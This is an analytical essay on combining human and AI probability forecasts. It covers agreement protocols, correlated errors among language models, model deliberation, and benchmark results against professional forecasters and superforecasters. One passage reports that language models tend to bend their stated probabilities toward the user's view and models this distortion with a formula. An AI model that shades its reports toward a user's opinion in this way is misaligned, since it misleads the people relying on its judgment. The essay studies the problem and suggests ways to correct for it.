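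More recent results on forecasting are mixed. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot study of 77 people who forecast real events on the prediction market Polymarket. Using Brier scores multiplied by 100 (lower is better), the 35 people without AI scored 14.7, and the four language models alone averaged 5.5. The 42 people who could use one of the models averaged about 13.6, so access to a much better forecaster hardly helped them as a group.

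Ming then sorted the 42 by how they had used the model:

| How people used the model | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly copied its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who checked a guess scored worse than 25, which is what they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Ming's abstract describes the copiers as matching the model, but their score was nearly twice as bad as the models' average, so they can't have copied it faithfully. The nine who reasoned with the model are the most hopeful sign that people can improve an AI's forecasts. But Ming formed the groups after the fact, and the difference between these nine and the models alone was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The market price was also public, so anyone who looked it up could have scored close to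 the market's 3.5.

People may keep weight on their own view out of habit rather than because they know something. In an online experiment in Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about city services, saw advice, and revised their answers. When two AI sources advised them, they kept about a third of the weight on their first guess. A principal who did the same after hearing 2% from both sources would move from 20% to 8%, whether her 20% rested on secret drafts or on little evidence.

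The evidence for human input is better where people have information the machine lacks. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Simple trading programs used 41 features of each paper, while human traders could read the whole text. Markets with both were at least as accurate as markets with only programs in most fields, but less accurate in marketing and education. Chakravorti and colleagues also describe a large field experiment in retail forecasting by Revilla and colleagues. Human adjustment improved long-range forecasts in stable conditions, but automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty. A forecast about a treaty is both long-range and uncertain, so it's hard to say which finding applies.

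People also add less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can still be sure of gaining from it if its signal is at least minimally related to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of gaining only if the AI is better or her own judgment is worse.

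Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of GPT-5 and those of human forecasters on ForecastBench. This probably overstates how alike the two are. Both had error scores far worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, which makes the data hard to interpret. And if an error is the difference between forecast and outcome, a high correlation is almost inevitable. The forecasters in the earlier example, who say either 2% or 18%, would have errors with a correlation of 0.93 even though their evidence was separate, because the same rare events surprise them both. For predictions about 43 social science experiments, Byun and Wilder found a correlation of only 0.22.

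A group can rely too much on an AI even if each member uses it perfectly. Suppose ten people and an AI estimate a quantity, and all eleven are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. The AI says 60, and the people's first guesses average 100. Each person does best by moving halfway to the AI's figure, so their revised estimates average 80. That average gives the AI as much weight as all ten people combined. The best estimate weights all eleven equally and is about 96. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes correcting for this by moving the revised average toward or away from the average first guess. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the AI, the unaided group and the assisted group, and often more so. The method only works if people write down their own forecasts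 before they see the AI's.

### Telling the advisor and asking again

The principal can show the advisor her evidence and ask again, as in the earlier example of the drafts, instead of setting her reasons aside or combining them with the advisor's number herself. Lange also suggests this. The advisor's information then includes hers, so she can adopt the new number without guessing how much weight her evidence deserves.

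*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) offers some support for this kind of exchange. People who worked with an AI on problems improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, and they also improved on problems the AI couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice without any conversation, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

But the principal can't always hand over her evidence. The drafts may be confidential, or her opinion may come from years of experience that she can't put into words. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who notices how a patient reacts to touch. The principal and the advisor can still exchange probabilities.

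The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same probability for an event if they started from the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. To see why the result holds, suppose it is common knowledge that the principal's probability is 20%. Then it is 20% in every situation compatible with what they commonly know, so the probability given only that common knowledge is an average of 20%s, which is 20%. By the same argument, the probability given only that common knowledge must also equal the advisor's figure. Because they share a prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so the advisor's figure is also 20%.

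The principal and the advisor need to state their probabilities more than once, because each may revise after hearing the other's. In the treaty case with separate evidence, the advisor says 2%, and the principal moves from 20% to 4.4% and says so. If the advisor knows that they share a base rate of 10%, it can work out that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and it moves to 4.4% as well.

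Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a model in which the exchange takes longer. In a version with three coins, an event's probability starts at 50% and changes as follows:

- It goes up 20 points if the first coin is heads, and down 20 if it is tails.
- It goes up 15 points if the first two coins match, and down 15 if they don't.
- It goes up 10 points if the number of tails among all three is even, and down 10 if it is odd.

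The advisor sees the first and third coins, both heads. The principal sees the second, which is tails. The advisor says 70%, because it can't yet tell whether the first two coins match. The principal infers that the first coin is heads, sees that hers doesn't match, and says 55%. The advisor now knows that the second coin is the only tail, and says 45%. The principal has nothing to add, so they agree on 45%, which is the right answer given all three coins.

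If they had told each other only whether the event was more likely than not, both would have kept saying yes, and the advisor would never have learned about the second coin. Shi and colleagues show that exchanging only yes-or-no answers in this example leads to the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

### How much talk is needed?

Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that agreement doesn't have to take long, however much evidence each side has. As Collina and colleagues restate the result, two Bayesians with the same prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ). For a 90% chance of coming within 10 percentage points, this is on the order of 1,000 messages. Few people would exchange that many, but this is an upper limit, and the coin example took only three.

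The two can agree without having shared all they know. In the earlier example of the two matching coins, both forecasters say 50% and agree at once, but neither learns what the other saw.

A common prior is hard to meet in practice, since a principal and an AI may well differ about how often treaties of this kind come about. Neither is a perfect Bayesian, either. Collina and colleagues replace both requirements with a condition they call conversation calibration. Over many questions, each party's forecasts must be calibrated given what the other has just said. For example, among the questions where the principal said 20% and the advisor answered 5%, the event should happen 5% of the time. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any forecasting model into one that approximately meets the condition.

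If both parties meet this condition, they come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of questions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which matches Aaronson's result. Whenever a calibrated party answers with a number more than ε away from the other's, the average squared error on such questions falls by at least ε². If more than a fraction δ of questions were still in dispute after K rounds, the average squared error across all questions would have fallen by more than Kδε². It can't fall by more than 1, so K can't exceed 1/(ε²δ). The falling error also explains why the final forecasts are more accurate than either party's first ones. If the principal only says which action she favors, and the two need only agree on an action that both consider nearly the best, the limit drops to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same 10% margins.

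These guarantees are more useful to a doctor who sees thousands of patients than to someone who asks about one treaty, because calibration is a property of many forecasts. They also require the principal to be calibrated. For a single question, Collina and colleagues' guarantee again requires both parties to be Bayesians with a common prior.

The parties must also say what they believe, as *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) points out about such protocols. Even an advisor with no wish to mislead may fail to do so, because language models tend to bend toward the user's view. Shi and colleagues represent this with the formula

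report = ½ + c × (own probability − ½) + λ × (other's last report − ½)

where c measures over- or underconfidence and λ measures how strongly the other's view pulls on the report. Suppose the principal had seen the first coin and said 70%, and the advisor, having seen the second, believes 55%. If c is 1 and λ is 0.75, the advisor reports 70%. The principal would think it had nothing to add, when it had evidence that should have lowered her probability by 15 points.

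If she has enough past exchanges to estimate c and λ, she can undo the distortion and recover the 55%. Shi and colleagues found that a similar correction consistently helped language models solving mazes together. Without it, the models' probabilities were often no more useful than a bare choice of move. If she lacks such a record, she can give the advisor the drafts and not mention her 20%. She can also ask the same question in two fresh conversations, claiming to believe 20% in one and 1% in the other, and see how far apart the answers are.

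## How much is agreement among several AI models worth?

Scott Alexander asked two systems about the treaty. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%, and the simplified example replaced them with a single advisor. The second forecast may add little to the first if both systems read the same articles and run on similar models. A principal may still feel surer after hearing both, because the systems seem to have reached the same conclusion separately. To isolate the effect of a second advisor, suppose for now that the principal has no evidence of her own and starts from the base rate of 10%.

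### The effective number of advisors

The arithmetic is easiest for advisors who estimate a quantity. Suppose that *n* advisors are equally accurate, that their errors have variance σ² and average zero, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average estimate then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors were independent, *k* advisors would have an average with variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

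*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number of advisors, or how many independent advisors would be as informative as the correlated group.

| Correlation *r* | 2 advisors | 5 advisors | 10 advisors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Each advisor's error can be split into a part that all of them share and a part of its own, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does for language models. The upper limit is 1/*r* because averaging more advisors gradually cancels the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

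*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) models dependent advisors and finds that their combined opinion is quite sensitive to how dependent they are. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives upper bounds on what such a group can be worth and calls them "remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that in some cases one can only put bounds on how many independent experts a dependent group is equivalent to.

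The same number applies to probabilities if the advisors are calibrated and equally informative, and if their log-odds are normally distributed with a correlation of *r* among questions with the same outcome and base rate. The principal should then work out how far each forecast is from the base rate in log-odds, take the average, and multiply it by *k*. FutureSearch's 1% is 2.40 below the base rate and Preseen's 2.2% is 1.60 below it, so the average is 2.00.

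| Correlation *r* | Effective number | Probability of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5% |

The top row comes from multiplying the odds as if the evidence were separate, and the bottom row from averaging the log-odds. Two equally good advisors with a correlation of 1 would have given identical forecasts, so the bottom row is a limit that the principal can approach but not reach.

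With more advisors, a wrong assumption about *r* leads to a much larger error. If ten models all give the treaty a 2% chance, a principal who treats them as independent will put its chances at about one in 200 million. If the correlation between the models is 0.8, the right figure is 1.4%.

The formula also assumes that the advisors are equally informative. A model's informativeness here is the gap between its average log-odds on questions that turn out yes and on those that turn out no, divided by the spread within each group. If the weaker of two models is 80% as informative as the stronger and their correlation is 0.8, the weaker one adds nothing, because its forecast is a noisy copy of the stronger model's, as in the nested case. A principal with one clearly better advisor may therefore gain nothing by consulting others.

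### What the correlation has to measure

Estimating *r* from the correlation between two models' forecast errors overstates their dependence, because unlikely outcomes tend to push both errors in the same direction. An appendix to *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives the formula for experts whose forecasts of a quantity are entirely independent. The correlation of their errors is the variance of the outcome divided by the sum of the outcome and forecast variances. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 3 and forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, the errors of these independent forecasts have a correlation of 0.9.

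The errors of the two forecasters who say either 2% or 18% had a correlation of 0.93. The formula would therefore count the pair as 1.04 advisors, but they are worth two because their evidence is separate.

The principal needs to know how closely the forecasts match among questions with the same outcome. She can split the resolved questions into those that turned out yes and those that turned out no, then calculate the correlation between the models' log-odds within each group. For the two forecasters above, both correlations would be zero.

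She also has to decide which base rate to use. If some questions are near-certainties and others are long shots, two models' forecasts will be correlated simply because both models can tell which is which. A principal who gives each question its own base rate has already accounted for that knowledge, so she should subtract the base rate's log-odds from each forecast's log-odds before comparing the models.

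Testing models on questions with known answers, such as the boiling point of lead, removes the bad luck that can make a sound forecast wrong. When two models make the same mistake on such a question, the cause must lie in the models, the question or the answer key.

### Shared news, shared training and copying

Two models may depend on each other because they read the same news. Clemen studied dependence of this sort in 1987, in *Combining Overlapping Information*. Shared news is still good evidence, but the principal should count it only once. If she can estimate what it would justify by itself, she can multiply the two forecasts' odds and divide by the odds based on the shared news, where she would otherwise divide by the base rate. Suppose the public record of arms control would take anyone from 10% to 3%, and that beyond this record the two systems found separate evidence. The combined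 odds are then

(1/99) × (22/978) / (3/97), or a probability of 0.7%.

The same calculation works if both systems started with the price on a prediction market and adjusted it using their own evidence. If one system copied the other's forecast, the copy adds nothing. The principal can sometimes detect this kind of dependence by comparing the source lists the systems return.

Shared training is harder to correct for. Suppose that most writing about diplomacy is too gloomy, and that both models learned from it. Both forecasts will then be too low, even if the systems read different news articles and all of them were excellent. A correlation doesn't show a constant bias like this, because calculating it involves subtracting each model's average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the probability of "yes" on Metaculus questions by an average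 of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively. Averaging the three would leave a bias of 11 points. The principal has to remove it by recalibrating with the constant *a* from the earlier formula.

Models may have learned some of their biases from people, so human forecasters may not be fully independent of them either. Spiro compared the models' average errors in five subject areas with those of Metaculus's human community. Before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, though five points are too few to prove much. People could also copy the models. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the community's forecasts moved toward the models', but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it doesn't rule out some copying.

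### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence about shared errors comes from tests with an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that each answered about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models in the other set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

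Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after they controlled for company and architecture. A principal who picks the best advisors may therefore end up with ones that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes. Part of this effect may come from the questions. A strong model gets the easy ones right, so its remaining mistakes are on questions with a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, which other strong models would miss too.

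Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number of independent judges directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. Counting the people's majority label as correct, Kohli found that the models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time.

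People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human labelers agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The panel's agreement was still useful evidence. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with 28% overall. Unanimity therefore raised the odds that the answer was right from about 2.6:1 to about 10:1. But if the judges had been equally accurate and independent, their unanimous answers would have been wrong only about once in 5,000.

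Choosing models from different developers doesn't help much. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the remedy is weak. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

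*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than a modest gain in diversity. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%.

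Gorbett and colleagues measured both effects in 15 openly available models from five families. They mostly read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from the same family is a poor guide to how often both will accept a false claim.

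### Asking the same model thirty times

A principal can also ask one model the same question repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models answered 529 of them, about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each into the model's average error on that problem and a remainder that varied between answers.

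The average error on each problem accounted for about 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from one model were worth only 1.10 independent ones. Averaging the answers of a team of thirty typically gave an error 1.7% smaller than a single answer's. If repeated answers had been unbiased on each problem, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%.

Repeated answers to the same problem were independent once the model's average error on that problem was known. They scattered randomly around the wrong number. A principal who asks one model many times and gets a tight cluster of forecasts has therefore learned how consistent the model is, but not how accurate it is.

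Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so answers from thirty different models of this kind would be worth about 1.65 independent answers. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated on each problem. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. These were mostly small models that answered without extended reasoning, and the results may differ for the much stronger systems a principal would consult.

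### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also developed a way to prove that two models share errors when nobody knows the right answers. They take pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and researchers can count these cases without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs on which this happens, which they call the consistency floor, is a minimum for the rate of shared error.

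In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% and the actual rate is 10%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct ones.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the minimum accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It accounts for a smaller share when the models are more consistent, because nearly all of a consistent model's errors are undetectable.

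The principal can run a similar check on forecasts by asking each model, in separate conversations, for the probability that there will be a treaty and the probability that there won't. If both models answer 6% and 90%, each model's answers add up to 96% instead of 100%, so at least one figure from each must be off by 2 points or more. If both answer 2% and 98%, they pass, but she still doesn't know whether 2% is too low. Strong forecasting systems will probably pass most of the time, so passing shouldn't reassure her much.

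### Evidence from real forecasts

Only a few studies measure how strongly different models' errors are correlated on questions about the future. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three act as "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so a surprising outcome shifts all three errors in the same direction, and this accounts for some unknown part of the 0.77. The models were also old and answered without searching for news. They had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, although removing the questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the result.

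In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked instead which models improve a team. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models, one of which they had trained specifically to forecast. They tried the 101 permitted ways of drawing five forecasts from those models and averaging them. The best team had two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

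GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that leaving either out cost less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 cost 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model alone. Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an old identity for averages:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

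Averaging forecasts of 1% and 2.2% gives a Brier score only 0.00004 better than the mean of their separate scores, whatever the outcome. For forecasts of 2% and 20%, the improvement is 0.0081.

The gains are small, and they are somewhat overstated because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it. They report no confidence intervals and regard only the ranking of the models' contributions as robust. The result need not contradict the Fermi study, where no mixture beat the best model, because the five forecasting models were within a few points of each other. Models that differ from the rest help most when all are about equally good, but if one is much better, its lead matters more.

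The studies with answer keys are a better guide to why models err together than to the right value of *r* for forecasts. A tendency that comes from training should affect forecasts too. Systems that search the news have a further source of dependence that models answering from memory lack, though their searches may return different results. The studies' correlations also need converting, because the correlation between two models' right-or-wrong results is lower than the correlation between the judgments behind them. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close each model came to answering differently. If each verdict depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed error crosses a threshold, and each model is wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.39 between verdicts implies one of about 0.58 between the hidden errors, close to the 0.59 for Fermi estimates from different models.

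### What happens when models confer

If dependence limits what several models are worth, letting them exchange arguments might help. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tried this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models worked in groups of three. Each made its own forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then revised. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

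| Group | Information | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies did slightly worse, if anything. This would be expected if a copy can offer few arguments that the model hasn't already considered. But only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for running four tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about pooling information, because the extra facts didn't significantly improve the models' first forecasts.

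Fortuna and Bertalanič found a greater danger in their Fermi estimation teams, most of which consisted of copies of one model. Over three rounds of answers, the copies saw each other's estimates and revised their own. This reduced the spread within teams by 93% but did not change the error that the copies shared on each problem. By the end, for most of the models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on at least half of the problems. Copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved about as much as those that saw them.

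Agreement after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement before it. A principal who wants her models to confer should record each model's forecast first. If four models start between 1% and 15% and all end at 2%, she should not treat this as four separate forecasts of 2%.

### Setting the correlation with few resolved forecasts

A principal can estimate *r* from the models' forecasts on many resolved questions. With 30 questions and a true correlation of 0.6, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.12, which is good enough for most purposes. For new models, she may have forecasts on hardly any resolved questions.

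Unresolved questions can help, because models that depend heavily on each other will seldom be far apart. In the model with normally distributed log-odds,

*r* = 1 − *d*² / (2*s*²)

where *d* is the typical gap between the two models' log-odds (the root mean square, after she has corrected any constant lean) and *s* is the standard deviation of one model's log-odds among questions with the same outcome and base rate. She can measure *d* today by asking both models about fifty open questions, and she needs outcomes only for *s*, which she can take from the record of either model or a similar one. The treaty forecasts are 0.80 apart in log-odds. If that is a typical gap and *s* is 1.3, *r* is about 0.8.

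Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that doesn't require forecasts. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after adjusting for length and for which characters appear. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs whose answers had less structure in common gave the same wrong answer less often. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The measure can help a principal choose a second advisor from several candidates, but it doesn't give her a value for *r*.

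Otherwise she has to estimate the correlation herself. Experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) suggest that people get somewhat better at this with experience and training, and that averaging the results of several methods can help. For AI forecasters, I would be suspicious of any guess below about 0.6. Even small models answering Fermi problems from memory had a correlation of 0.59, and stronger models that read the same news may be more alike. Two runs of one model probably have a correlation of 0.9 or above.

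If the correlation *r* is between 0.6 and 1, the treaty's probability is between 0.9% and 1.5%, so a principal who is confident that *r* is high doesn't need to know its exact value.

She should worry more about whether the two systems would fail together. Suppose, as before, that each system's report has a 20% chance of being uninformative, that she would give the treaty a 20% chance without the reports, and that failed and sound systems are equally likely to give these reports. Suppose also that she would give the treaty 1.5% if at least one system were sound. Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a 4% chance that both have failed if failures are independent, and 16.8% if they have a correlation of 0.8. Her probability for the treaty is then 2.2% in the first case and 4.6% in the second. A funder with a threshold of 3% would support work on the treaty only in the second case. Similar systems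 would probably fail for the same reason on a question about an unprecedented treaty.

### When the models disagree

In the model with equally good advisors, the combined forecast depends only on the average of the advisors' log-odds. Forecasts of 1% and 2.2% give the same answer as two forecasts of 1.5%, so moderate disagreement is no reason to move back toward the base rate.

Disagreement is often a sign that a question is hard. When Kohli's nine judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when they were unanimous. But many errors produce no disagreement. With the probes Gorbett and colleagues tested, the second model disagreed with only about two-fifths of the better model's mistakes.

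A large gap can also be a sign that something has gone wrong. With *r* at 0.8 and *s* at 1.3, two sound systems will typically differ by about 0.8 in log-odds, as FutureSearch and Preseen did. If one had given the treaty 1% and the other 15%, the gap would have been 2.9, more than three times the typical size. Two sound systems would almost never differ that much, so more likely one had failed, found something important that the other missed, or assumed a different deadline. The principal should compare their sources and readings of the question before she combines the numbers.

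## What does the record of AI forecasters show so far?

In her calculations, the principal has mostly assumed that the advisor forecasts better than she does. The best evidence on whether real systems do comes from tests in which people and AI systems forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcomes. Backtests, which use events that have already happened, are quicker to run but harder to trust. *AIA Forecaster* reported in 2025 that its system had equaled superforecasters in a backtest. Metaculus (2026) did not consider such results conclusive, because a model's training or web searches can reveal the outcomes.

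### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that includes a leaderboard of models that all get the same prompt, tournaments for bots that developers build, and human forecasts for comparison. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, all of which resolved by the end of May. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1 (it was). Others asked for a number, such as the average price of gasoline in April, or for a choice among several options.

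Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

For the bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team scores

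100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the advisor with its 2% for the treaty played against the principal with her 20%, it would gain 20 points if no treaty came and lose 230 if one did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
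| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were clearly behind the professionals. A score of −20.03 means, roughly, that they gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did. In both 2026 seasons the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, though the summer interval extends to a lead of about six points for either team. That interval is implied by the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

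The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four of them did. Bots do better in small teams. Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, because each new member was weaker than the last. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A principal will probably do worse by polling every model she can find than by asking a few good ones.

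Both companies whose systems Alexander consulted about the treaty had bots in the spring tournament. Preseen's two bots came second and fifth. FutureSearch's bot finished 41st because the ranking adds up points and it answered only 51 questions, but its average score would have put it in the top five. The forecasts Alexander was rejecting therefore came from two of the stronger developers, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

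These records belong to whole systems, not to the language models inside them. Metaculus also enters its own bots, most of which give different models the same short prompt and a summary of the news. The best of these simple bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is thus consulting a weaker forecaster than the systems that matched the professionals. In November, Alexander estimated that the general-purpose models were only about six months behind and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

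### Superforecasters from 2024

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, uses superforecasters as its human standard. A program generates half of its questions, called dataset questions, from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of violent conflicts. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

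By July 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Those three results support parity less strongly, though none meets the usual standard for a statistically significant difference.

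AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on dataset questions, which suit a machine because they mostly involve looking up data and calculating base rates. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events and would include a question about the treaty.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*, mainly because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and research from the original Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company also doubts that market questions are as different as they sound. A forecaster could use a database to approach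 two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment suspects that the top systems may partly be copying market prices.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the main point. The superforecasters never saw the newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done, and it warns that this estimate grows less reliable over time. It adds that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than beating them.

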